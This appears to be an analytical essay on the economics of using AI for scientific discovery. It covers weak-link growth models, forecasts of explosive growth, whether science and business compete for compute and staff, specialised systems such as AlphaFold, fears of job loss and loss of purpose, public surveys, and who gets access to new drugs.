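1 ÷ output = (1/3 ÷ thinking) + (2/3 ÷ hands-on work)

At the start, 1 ÷ output = 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, so output is 1. If AI makes thinking unlimited, the first term falls to zero. Then 1 ÷ output = 2/3, so output rises to 1.5, a gain of at most 50 percent.

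The 50 percent is right only for one value of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. At 1 or more, enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. For values below 1, Jones and Tonetti show that making a share s of the economy unlimited multiplies output by

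(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. The sum above used 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software, 2% of GDP (%) | Gain from unlimited thinking, a third of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 238 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

There is fairly good evidence for a low value. Estimates of how easily machines replace workers mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits because firms also respond to cheap machines by automating new tasks. Spending on computers also points to a low value. If computing could easily replace other things, its share of income should have risen as it became cheaper, but the share that US businesses pay for computers has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

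However, the 19 percent is too low an estimate of what AI could add. The formula holds the amount of hands-on work fixed, as if people whose thinking jobs were automated stopped working. If they all moved into hands-on work, and had the skills and equipment to do it as well as the people already there, the amount of hands-on work would rise by half and output by nearly 80 percent (1.19 × 1.5). Few accountants would immediately make good electricians, so the real gain would be smaller, but it could still exceed 19 percent.

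Jones and Tonetti also simulated how automation could develop. In their model, new ideas make machines better, firms give more tasks to the better machines, and the extra output pays for more research. If this continues as it has in US business since 1950, output in 2040, 20 years after the simulation starts, will be only about 4 percent above its old path. The figure for 2060 was 19 percent in their January draft, 13 percent in their March draft and 15 percent in Charles Jones's slides from May. For about the next 75 years, output follows almost the same path whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of them for ever.

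The same model can also produce very fast growth. If machines everywhere improved as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth would reach 13 percent a year by 2040, and output would be about three times its level on the old path. The elasticity is 0.3 in both cases, so the weak-link effect is equally strong. The cases differ in how fast firms automate the tasks that people still do.

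When capital's share of income is steady, each 1 percent of the remaining human tasks that firms automate in a year adds about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1.43 percentage points to growth in income per person.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year (%) | Growth this adds (points a year) | Tasks left for people after 20 years, out of every 100 now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (US business since 1950) | 2.4 | 71 |
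| 4.2 (computer makers, 1987 to 2017) | 6 | 42 |
| 7 | 10 | 23 |

Growth of 10 percent a year would require firms to keep automating about four times as fast as they have since 1950. Whether they can depends a lot on which tasks are left, because an economy that has automated all its paperwork but none of its nursing can't keep up that pace without robots that can nurse.

### When growth takes off

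Broad automation could keep raising output if machines did all the work of making more machines. The light bulb, by contrast, raised productivity growth only until most people had one, as *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) points out. Today about $250 of machines and buildings, operated by people, produces $100 of output a year. Suppose robots and AI did all the work at the same ratio. If the economy put half its output into new machines and 5 percent of the old ones wore out each year, the stock would grow by 50 ÷ 250 − 5 percent = 15 percent a year, without new ideas. Today's economy can't do this because there would soon be too few people to operate the extra machines.

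The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find in their review of the research that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would bring that rise sooner but might not cause it alone. This is the best support for Erdil and Barnett's view that broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten or more times faster than it does now. But that would require automating nearly everything, including mining, building and power generation, and AI can't create more land.

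In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that automating research could cause very fast growth even with much less automation elsewhere. They model an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let AI companies run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research.

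Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI software makes AI researchers productive enough to find another 6 percent. That leads to 3.6 percent, then 2.2, and the process fades. If better chips and extra money for research add another 5 percent for every 10 percent improvement, the first 10 percent leads to 11 percent, then to 12.1, and progress keeps getting faster. Neither effect is enough by itself, but together they overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and only 5 percent of research tasks in other fields. Growth in the simulation accelerates without limit within six years.

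Erdil and Barnett doubt that software research could do this alone, because AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. AI software efficiency and the computing power used for experiments have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that one depends on the other. If computing and research effort replaced each other no more easily than machines and workers do in US factories, the acceleration would stop before software became ten times more efficient. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance, in its authors' judgment, that better software could keep AI progress accelerating by itself, about 65 percent that better chip designs could, and about 80 percent that making more chips could.

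Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI progress is to accelerating without extra people or chips. They measured progress with an index that combines many tests of AI models. For progress to accelerate this way, they calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since programmers began using AI agents, the gain has been about 9 percent a point and rising. So a self-sustaining acceleration doesn't seem to have begun, but it could begin soon. The estimate relies on reports of how much faster AI engineers work, and they call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

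AI could also improve quickly at AI research without improving much at other useful work, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues take seriously. This matters for the case for discovery because, in all of these models, the research that could set off very fast growth is on software and chips. An AI system that excels at making AI programs more efficient might be no better at finding the cause of Alzheimer's.

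### How soon machines take over the remaining tasks

The slow and fast forecasts differ mainly in how quickly they assume automation will proceed. Davidson and colleagues left bottlenecks out of an earlier draft. The later version includes them and finds that growth can still explode if automation spreads quickly enough to the tasks that would otherwise limit growth. Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast assumes that automation continues at about its historical pace. Their fast forecast has the same weak links and also ends in explosive growth, unless people must always do some of the tasks.

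Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) shows how much a growth forecast can depend on when AI is assumed to take over human work. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some jobs for several more decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to do whichever of these tasks the economy needs by about 2030, using general-purpose robots, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy instead of people.

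That date looks too early. Charles Jones points out that driverless cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 US government race, although driving is a single, well-defined task. Bayesian Investor replies that AI systems can now use what they learn from one task on others. This is a good reason to expect robots to improve faster than driverless cars did. But factories still have to build hundreds of millions of robots, and firms have been slow to use even the AI they can already buy as software.

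Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly because they expect different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they have different views on how fast AI will improve. Better AI test scores alone are therefore unlikely to settle the argument. Measuring each year how many tasks firms stop giving to people would help more.

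If weak links limit output as much as Jones and Tonetti think, whether AI works on the slowest step matters more than whether it does research or ordinary work. In drug development, that step may be an ordinary job, such as enrolling patients in trials.

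## Does more AI for science mean less AI for business?

Using AI for the slow steps of research need not take much from business, because the same general-purpose model can largely do both jobs, and business customers pay for most of its training. But science and business do compete for skilled researchers, and for computing power in fields that can use more of it. Some critics of AI companies would avoid this conflict by building specialised systems like AlphaFold instead of general models, because specialised systems need far fewer chips.

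### Who pays for training

Suppose training a model costs $5 billion. After running costs, business customers bring in $6 billion and scientists $100 million, so the developer makes $1.1 billion. Without the scientists, it would still make $1 billion. Without the business customers, it would lose $4.9 billion, so it wouldn't train the model. The scientists can use the model while covering only 2 percent of its training cost because business customers cover the rest.

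AI companies defend their commercial products with a similar argument. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that wider use brings in revenue and feedback from real work. Demis Hassabis said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that Google has to succeed commercially to pay for projects like AlphaFold and give the results away.

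The weakness of this argument is that business customers pay only for the training they want. Suppose another $200 million of training in chemistry would make the model much better at designing catalysts, but chemists would pay only $50 million more for the improved model. The developer won't do the training, even if better catalysts would be worth billions to everyone else.

A profitable company also has to be willing to spend its profits on science. Hassabis's decision to release AlphaFold free reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue (Scientific American, *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*). In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to help found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean said that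 a team outside a public company has more room to make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). But Alphabet, Google's parent, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and supplies its computing power, so Google's commercial success is helping to pay for this project too.

### Altman's choice

Altman (2025) wrote in the September blog post *Abundant Intelligence* that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer, or could tutor every student on earth. If computing power is short, he wrote, people will have to choose between them, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." Ten gigawatts is nearly twice New York City's average power use, based on a figure the journalist Karen Hao gives in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire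 of AI*.

Altman's example doesn't set science against cost-cutting. Tutoring every child would be a transformative use of AI rather than a way to save on tutors' pay, because most children have never had a private tutor.

Altman's figures also make the choice look less stark. In June 2025 he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. If 1.5 billion schoolchildren each asked a tutor 50 questions a day, they would use about 26 gigawatt-hours a day, or a little over one gigawatt of continuous power. A tutor that talks or reasons at length would need much more, but simple tutoring might take only about a tenth of the ten gigawatts. Altman also wants to build a gigawatt of capacity every week, and at that rate whichever project came second would wait ten weeks. He also gave no reason to think that ten gigawatts would be enough to cure cancer.

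A week after that post, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. Four days later Altman wrote that people were making far more videos than the company had expected, many of them for very small audiences, and that it would have to "somehow make money" from them. Spending computing power on videos that hardly anyone watches is hard to reconcile with the earlier post's warning that the world may have to choose between curing cancer and teaching children. Altman had written at the launch that it was easy to imagine AI video turning into a "slop feed". He had promised to make significant changes if the app didn't leave most users better off, and to drop it if those changes failed.

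The usual defence of popular products, that they pay for research, applies only to those that earn more than they cost to run. Sora was not yet earning that much, and it was using chips that science or paying customers could have used.

### When more computing power helps

AlphaFold's database shows how much computing power can do for science. Hassabis told the interview series Huge Conversations that his team had planned a server to which biologists would send proteins one at a time. During the meeting he worked out on his phone that the team could simply predict every known protein within a year. At 10 seconds each, 200 million proteins take 2 billion seconds, or about 63 years on one machine, so 64 machines could finish in a year. If a machine costs $4 an hour, the job costs about $2.2 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure every half hour in the third quarter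 of 2026. (The $2.2 million leaves out the cost of developing AlphaFold.)

Suppose a drug laboratory has to test 1,000 molecules to find one good enough for animal tests. A computer designs the molecules in four weeks. The laboratory can make and test 20 a week, so it needs 50 weeks to get through them all. Ten times the computing power would shorten the design work to a few days, but making and testing the molecules would still take 50 weeks.

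The laboratory could also spend the extra computing power on better predictions. If these meant it had to test only 500 molecules, the search would take 4 + 25 = 29 weeks. Isomorphic Labs takes this approach. Hassabis says its software can check within minutes whether a proposed molecule will also stick to any of the body's other 20,000 or so proteins, which could cause side effects. Chemists then make and test only the best candidates.

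The table compares these cases. The last row uses Hassabis's average of ten years to develop a drug.

| Project | Time now | Time with ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting 200 million proteins on 10 machines | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |
| Finding a drug molecule, with the same laboratory tests | 54 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Finding a drug molecule, if better predictions halve the tests | 54 weeks | 29 weeks |
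| Developing the whole drug, if better predictions halve the tests | 10 years | 9.5 years |

Moving computing power from offices to the protein project would be well worth it, because it would make the project ten times faster. For the drug, the same move would save at most half a year out of ten, unless the better predictions also mean fewer drugs fail in trials. A developer who wants to help medicine should ask what the researchers are waiting for. If they are waiting for patients to enrol in a trial, more chips won't help them, and office customers would lose the use of those chips.

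Mathematics can use much more computing power because computers can check answers as well as find them. Weather forecasting can too, up to a point, since researchers can test models on past seasons.

Training a new general-purpose model takes so much computing power that Google didn't have enough for two such projects, Hassabis told Fortune. That is partly why it merged its two AI research groups in 2023. But the shortage affects science and business in the same way, because both use the resulting model.

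### Staff and data

A chip can run a chemistry program at night and customer service software in the morning, but a researcher who understands both proteins and neural networks has to choose where to work, and AI companies pay extremely well. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) compares AI companies' salaries to those of professional athletes and says that share packages can make early employees billionaires. Universities can't match that pay. In *Introductory Notes*, to an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and science, Manyika (2026), who leads research teams in the field, describes concern about a brain drain to private companies, where most AI-enabled science now takes place.

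The clearest case is Google DeepMind's breakup of its AlphaFold team. Most of the team's researchers now work on other projects, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind employees who co-wrote the AlphaFold papers have left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, moved in 2026 to Google's "Code Strike" team, which was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. A few months later he left for Anthropic.

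Scientists outside Google were less worried than that story suggests. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that tests protein predictions, told Scientific American that DeepMind had met its goal and that other groups were already carrying on the work. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Some of the team also stayed in science, at Isomorphic Labs or on projects in enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics.

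However, Moult also said that many related problems remain unsolved. Many proteins switch between several shapes, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. These problems matter a great deal for drug design. AlphaFold's developers would be well placed to work on them, so assigning some of those developers to programming tools was probably some loss to science.

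Senior managers face the same choice about their own time. Hassabis, who was then running both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic, told Fortune in early 2026 that he filled his days with meetings and did his research thinking between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. In August he gave up the day-to-day running of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist and spend more time on Isomorphic.

Data is different because the same data can train any number of models. The money and skill to produce new data are scarce, though. AlphaFold depended on about 130,000 measured protein shapes, which would cost $13 billion to measure again at $100,000 each, and no amount of computing power could have replaced them. A developer that pays experts to write examples of office work could pay chemists to run experiments instead, so science and business do compete for this money. The experiments would usually take longer, and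 rivals could learn from the results as soon as they were published.

### The case for specialised systems

Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* is about OpenAI, thinks society can get the benefits of AI without the general-purpose models that the big companies are building. She told Scientific American that people should put their "energy, time and talent" into systems like AlphaFold, because it solves a particular problem and its developers trained it on fairly few chips. She objects to general-purpose models because of the fossil fuels burned to power data centres, the treatment of low-paid workers who help train the models, and the power that a few companies gain. She regards artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a matter of faith, not science, and told The Intercept (2026) that there is a "very clear path" to AI's benefits without its "colossal cost".

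Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that people must not build such systems until they can guarantee the systems are secure. He wants "tool AI" instead, which has at most two of the three. AlphaFold is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. A driverless car is intelligent and autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers a chemist's questions is intelligent and general but not autonomous, because it responds only when asked.

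So Aguirre would allow much more than Hao. He would accept a general-purpose model as long as people kept it under close control. He might well object to the 950 Claude agents that searched biological data for 21 hours, since they come close to combining all three properties. Manyika describes a proposal in between from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own.

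Companies often justify building smarter AI by promising that it will cure cancer. Emilia Javorsky, also of the Future of Life Institute, questions that promise (AI Nexus Daily, *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?*, 2026). Her doubt is reasonable, since slow trials would hold back even a very intelligent system.

Hassabis unexpectedly supports this position. In 2025 he told The Guardian that if he'd had his way, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that." Unlike Hao, he wants AGI eventually. He explained to Huge Conversations in 2026 that, ideally, the best scientists would have built it slowly and together, as physicists work at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, even if it took a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, people would have benefited from many specialised systems like AlphaFold.

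This didn't happen, according to Hassabis, because language turned out to be much easier for AI than researchers had expected. ChatGPT then became hugely popular and set off a "ferocious" commercial race. He also sees advantages in how things went: progress is faster, the public can use models only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers would miss.

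The suggestion that a slower path might have cured cancer is hard to accept, because Alphabet tried much of that path. It founded Isomorphic in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, with money, excellent researchers and no chatbot to sell. In February 2026 Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes, but its first cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing. Hassabis hoped human trials would begin by the end of the year. As he told Fortune, knowing a protein's structure is only a small part of finding a drug. More systems like AlphaFold would probably have led to some discoveries sooner, but patients would still have had to wait for the trials.

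### How general and specialised systems did in 2026

The results of 2026 are strong evidence that specialised systems can't provide all the benefits. The Claude models that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and searched for new enzymes were general-purpose. According to TIME, even people in AI regard AlphaFold as "almost hopelessly narrow" because it can predict structures but can't carry out research.

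Protein folding was also unusually well suited to AI. The question was precise, biologists had already measured 130,000 examples, and a contest tested predictions against secret answers. Moult told Scientific American that DeepMind chose the problem partly because it would be clear whether they had succeeded. Few medical problems have these advantages. Nobody has 130,000 examples of successful Alzheimer's treatments for a model to learn from, so building "many AlphaFolds" would be harder than it sounds.

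Specialised systems are still the best for problems that fit them. Biologists predict protein structures with AlphaFold and its successors, and Outeiral (2026) calls AlphaFold 2 the most significant advance in computational biology this century. Weather services use networks trained only on weather. Google's model for spotting diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, has done 600,000 screenings, and partners in India and Thailand plan at least 6 million more over the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). None of these systems needs general abilities such as writing emails, and they use only a tiny share of the industry's computing power.

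Specialised systems don't necessarily protect workers, however. A driverless car is highly specialised, and it would replace the driver completely. Specialised systems also draw on commercial research into general AI. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a technique central to the transformer. Google researchers invented this type of network for translating languages, and chatbots are now built on it.

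Many of the best results have come from combining general models with specialised tools. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science team, attributes breakthroughs to pairing a powerful general model with an evaluator built for the field, in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*. The model proposes answers and the evaluator rejects the bad ones. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude and the mathematician guiding it found the argument, and Lean checked every step. In protein design, Claude ran specialised programs, and an outside laboratory tested the results.

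Kohli told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind's strategy, which had been to give each team one grand challenge, "has evolved". According to The Decoder, the company is now also building systems on its general-purpose model, Gemini, to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. That makes sense, but it could leave specialised scientific work short of money. Office customers will keep paying to improve Gemini because they use it, but they have no reason to pay for a better test of how drugs bind to proteins or for 100,000 new laboratory measurements. A government or charity that wants AI to do more for science would probably achieve the most by funding work like this, and business would lose very little.

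## Would cures make up for lost work, and who would get them?

Even if AI raised output and lengthened lives, some objections to it would remain, because people also care about having useful work and about who benefits. Most of the people cured with AI's help will not be those who lose their jobs to it. New drugs usually reach rich countries first. A push to use AI in biology would also take away work that some scientists love and make dangerous knowledge easier to find.

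### Cures and purpose

Ruxandra Teslo, a writer with a background in biology, thinks that promising cures doesn't address what people fear about AI. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) cites a poll suggesting that Americans now oppose new data centres more than new nuclear power plants. Opponents talk about water, electricity and noise, but Teslo suspects that these complaints stand in for a vaguer fear that machines will make people unnecessary. Losing a job is the most concrete form of that fear. Work gives people status, company and some control over their lives as well as money, and a cure for cancer wouldn't give these back to people who lose their jobs.

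Teslo argues that technology leaders keep bringing up cancer because everyone still agrees that health is good, while the decline of religion and civic life has left people with few words for dignity and purpose. Teslo calls curing disease "a very noble mission" but would not accept it in exchange for the "permanent deprecation of most humans' existence".

Teslo cites a Blue Research poll in which Americans overwhelmingly preferred a response to AI that creates well-paid jobs to one that provides income support. That fits the argument, but people might also prefer jobs because they doubt that a government would keep paying them, or would pay them as much as a job would.

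Teslo's argument also depends on cures coming with mass unemployment. Teslo doesn't try to show that they must, and so far economists have found no widespread job losses from AI. The argument is strong against the claim that cures justify whatever AI companies do. It is much weaker against a proposal to do more science and automate fewer offices, which would leave most people their jobs. The difficulty with that proposal is that the same general-purpose models do both science and office work.

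In *Will AI deny us agency?* (2026), Teslo argues that even with full employment, people might choose to hand over more and more of their thinking, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer run their own affairs. Teslo cites an eight-week study of 180 university students. Those with the most freedom to use AI wrote the best essays while they had it, but did worse than students with restricted use when everyone later wrote without it. One study of essays is thin evidence about a whole society, but it suggests that how people use AI matters as much as what they use it for, and a biologist can lose a skill as easily as an office worker.

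The usual reply is that people will find purpose elsewhere. In Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who dreads the automation of work, quotes Dario Amodei's suggestion that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting meaningless, yet people today don't feel that way about their own lives. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes the common view that other, often better, activities can provide the goods of work. A post titled *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares AI with earlier changes in which people lost a familiar world and their descendants became richer, and its writer is "happy to take that trade".

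These comparisons give reason for optimism about the grandchildren of people who lose their work, but little evidence about how those people themselves would fare. The last hunters may well have been miserable. Earlier changes also gave people new work because farms and factories needed them, while an AI that could do nearly everything might not need them.

### Would patients judge differently?

Someone who dies of cancer at 45 loses work and purpose too, so patients might well put cures first. If a pause in AI development delayed a treatment that would prevent 100,000 deaths a year by one year, 100,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. These deaths are easy to ignore because nobody can identify the people who would have been saved.

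The size of that loss depends on how long a pause in AI would delay the treatment. If patient trials are the slow step and the pause delays the treatment by only two months, the figure falls to about 17,000 deaths. Emilia Javorsky, who lost a parent to cancer, argues in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* that companies are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race. But 17,000 deaths is still a great many, and anyone who argues for a pause should take them into account.

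A reader replying to Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* points out that medicine already accepts such losses. Regulators could approve drugs faster, and some people die waiting because they don't. However, a trial mainly protects the patients who will take the drug, whereas a pause to save jobs would make patients wait for other people's benefit. The reader's other example, research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, is a closer comparison because limits on that work protect everyone, including people who would never have gained from it.

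Emma Pierson, a professor of AI, might benefit from AI-driven cures but wants AI to slow down. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, Pierson describes carrying a mutation that gives women a one in four risk of breast cancer by 40. Surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries at 35. Amodei was once Pierson's mentor, yet Pierson hopes that new models will disappoint.

Pierson's reasons differ from Teslo's. Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because patient data are limited and researchers can't experiment freely on people. Pierson also thinks doctors and scientists have yet to make full use of the AI systems they have. If curing cancer were the only result of more powerful AI, Pierson would cheer for it. The essay shows that a person at high risk can sensibly want a slower pace, but not that they would give up a likely cure to protect jobs. Patients as a group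 may also disagree with Pierson.

### What people say they want

Anthropic (2026) published the largest survey on these questions. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first at 48 percent, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36 percent. If people had chosen at random, each hope would have received about 18 percent (3 ÷ 17).

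To measure fears, YouGov listed 20 possible harms and let people mark as many as they liked before rating how worried they were. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried" and found that 64 percent worried about job loss, 56 percent about becoming unable to think for themselves and 52 percent about misinformation.

The 64 percent can't be compared with the 48 percent, as Anthropic itself says, because people could give only three hopes but as many as 20 fears. Someone mildly worried about jobs and desperate for a cancer cure would count once in each figure. Nobody asked people to choose between the two, so the survey can't show whether Americans would accept job losses in return for cures.

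Fear of losing a job was most common among people who never used AI. Seventy percent of them worried, compared with 54 percent of those who used it at work every day. Daily users may have learned AI's limits, or they may be people who worry less about new technology. The fear Teslo describes in *Will AI deny us agency?* seems to be mostly about the future. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependence would feel much disruption if AI vanished tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

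In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in each of several tasks. Seventy-four percent wanted it to have at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 66 percent in developing new medicines. Half of the respondents were more concerned than excited about AI's growing place in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

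People therefore seem to welcome the use of AI for discovery while disliking AI in general, which supports aiming it at science. But this doesn't justify letting AI companies decide on their own, since only 15 percent of the people in Anthropic's survey trusted them to make decisions about AI. Both polls predate most of 2026, when models improved a great deal.

### Who gets a new drug?

A patent lets a company charge much more for a drug than it costs to make, and this income pays for the research. The patent also determines who gets the drug first. Suppose a drug costs $40 per patient to make. One million patients live in rich countries that would pay $20,000 per patient, four million in middle-income countries that would pay $1,000, and five million in poor countries that would pay $50.

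| Price per patient | Patients treated (million) | Company's profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 everywhere | 1 | 20.0 |
| $1,000 everywhere | 5 | 4.8 |
| $50 everywhere | 10 | 0.1 |
| What each group of countries can pay | 10 | 23.9 |

With a single price, the company charges $20,000, and nine patients in ten go without the drug until the patent runs out. Charging each group what it can pay would be better for both the patients and the company. But companies are often wary of this, because traders may resell the cheap drugs in rich countries, and governments there may demand the lower price. The last five million patients add only $50 million to the profit, so the company may leave them out over even a small worry.

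HIV drugs reached poor countries years after rich ones. Saquinavir reached American patients in 1995. In 2000 a year of the standard drug combination still cost more than $10,000, which hardly anyone in the worst-affected African countries could afford. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered copies for $350 a year. Prices then fell further, and the same drugs eventually reached millions of people. Patents had delayed access in poor countries, and very many people died during the delay.

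AI could make drugs cheaper to discover without making them cheaper to buy, because a company with a patent charges what buyers will pay. Competition is more likely to bring prices down. If AI lets a rival design a different molecule against the same target within 18 months, the first company could lose its monopoly long before its patent expires. Buyers would then pay less, but a company that expects this has less reason to fund the first drug.

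Price is only one obstacle. Even software that reads scans perfectly can't help patients whose doctors don't order a scan. A 2024 essay, *"AI will cure cancer" misunderstands both AI and medicine*, describes Dr. Ruhoy, an American doctor with a brain tumour whose fellow neurologists blamed stress and wouldn't order a scan. By the time Ruhoy had surgery, the tumour was too large to remove completely. In a British study that the essay cites, almost one in three patients with brain tumours saw doctors at least five times before getting the right diagnosis.

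Some products may not help even the people who can afford them. The US company Everlywell charges $249 for an AI test that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram, and insurance doesn't cover it. Schwitzer's *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (2026) quotes the family doctor Kenny Lin, who says nobody knows whether a more accurate estimate improves patients' health. In earlier trials, drugs that lower the risk led to fewer diagnoses but no fewer deaths from breast cancer. Bettelheim reports that AI is also making ordinary American health care more expensive, because software that takes notes for doctors documents treatment more thoroughly.

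A discovery can reach poor people at once if a government or charity pays. India's government paid for the monsoon messages that 38 million farmers received, and Google DeepMind gave AlphaFold's predictions away. But using a free result is easier than helping to produce the next one. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, warns that rich institutions will get AI for science first and that the gap may be permanent, with poorer laboratories supplying results to systems they can't use.

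### Who gains from cheaper work?

The benefits of automation reach people mainly through lower prices. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers should therefore hope AI does their tasks much better than they do, because AI that is only slightly better would still replace them but barely lower prices.

More than 80 percent of American workers farmed in the 18th century and fewer than 2 percent do now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Farmers get about 10 cents a pound for corn, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, so the bag would still cost about $3.90 if growing corn became free. Nearly all of the price pays for later steps such as transport, processing and shops, many of which machines do badly. Medicine might follow the same course. If AI made diagnosis very cheap, hospitals would still need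 nurses to give the treatment, and more patients would come.

Workers who can't move to those steps don't benefit in this way. In 1830 English farm labourers, who had little land and no vote, rioted against the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. There were few riots in areas with other jobs. In middle-income countries, most workers who leave call centres move to similar or worse-paid jobs. The savings may also go abroad. A phone company's customers in Ohio could each save a few dollars while an agent in Manila loses their job.

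If machines one day did everything, no such steps would remain. According to AI Frontiers, this is far off, but nearly all income would then go to the owners of the machines unless governments shared it out. Togelius (2025) argues in *Making AI Political* that power is already concentrated because only a few developers can afford to build the most powerful models.

### Tools that make skills more valuable

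Acemoglu and colleagues would put AI that makes workers' skills more valuable ahead of both cures and cost-cutting. Such AI answers Teslo's objection better than a cure does, because workers keep their roles and become better at them. It also benefits people through their wages, so they don't have to wait for a patent to expire or a price to fall.

The company with 600 support agents gained $5 million from its chatbot, which cost $25 million and saved $30 million in pay. Another tool might cost $5 million a year and teach the agents to settle insurance claims, so that each produces $20,000 more a year, or $12 million in all. If the agents and the company share that equally, each agent earns $10,000 more and the company gains $1 million after paying for the tool. The total gain is $7 million, $2 million more than the chatbot's, but the company still buys the chatbot because it keeps all of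 the $5 million.

Those numbers were chosen to favour the tool, and nobody knows how many such tools developers could build. Their benefits would also go first to people who already have jobs and skills, and raising an insurance agent's pay does nothing for a child with malaria. AI can best serve both goals in places such as a village clinic, where a tool that helps a nurse diagnose eye disease makes the nurse's skills more useful and gives patients care they never had.

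Acemoglu and colleagues and AI Frontiers disagree about what should happen to the jobs AI can do. If displaced workers quickly find good work elsewhere, AI Frontiers is right to want the most powerful automation possible. If they don't, there is a strong case for tools that keep them in their jobs, even if those tools lower prices less.

### What scientists would lose

Using AI for discovery can also take away work that scientists tend to value highly. In a December 2025 blog post, *Please, don't automate science!*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius objected to colleagues who want machines to replace researchers at every stage. Togelius argued that contributing to knowledge gives researchers' lives meaning, and that a faster cure for cancer would not be worth it if people could never do science again.

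*In defence of the human agency*, a response to that debate, partly agrees. It argues that people use "curing cancer", like "think about the children", to defend what they would otherwise struggle to justify. It also expects AI scientists to arrive well before robots that can pick fruit, so machines would take over some of the most enjoyable work and leave people the drudgery.

Part of the satisfaction of science is that somebody needed the answer, whereas a game is worth playing for its own sake. So the fact that chess players still enjoy chess although computers beat them doesn't fully answer Togelius. Even so, scientists' enjoyment is a weak reason to make patients wait. Researchers are also a small share of all workers, and society pays them mainly for what they find out.

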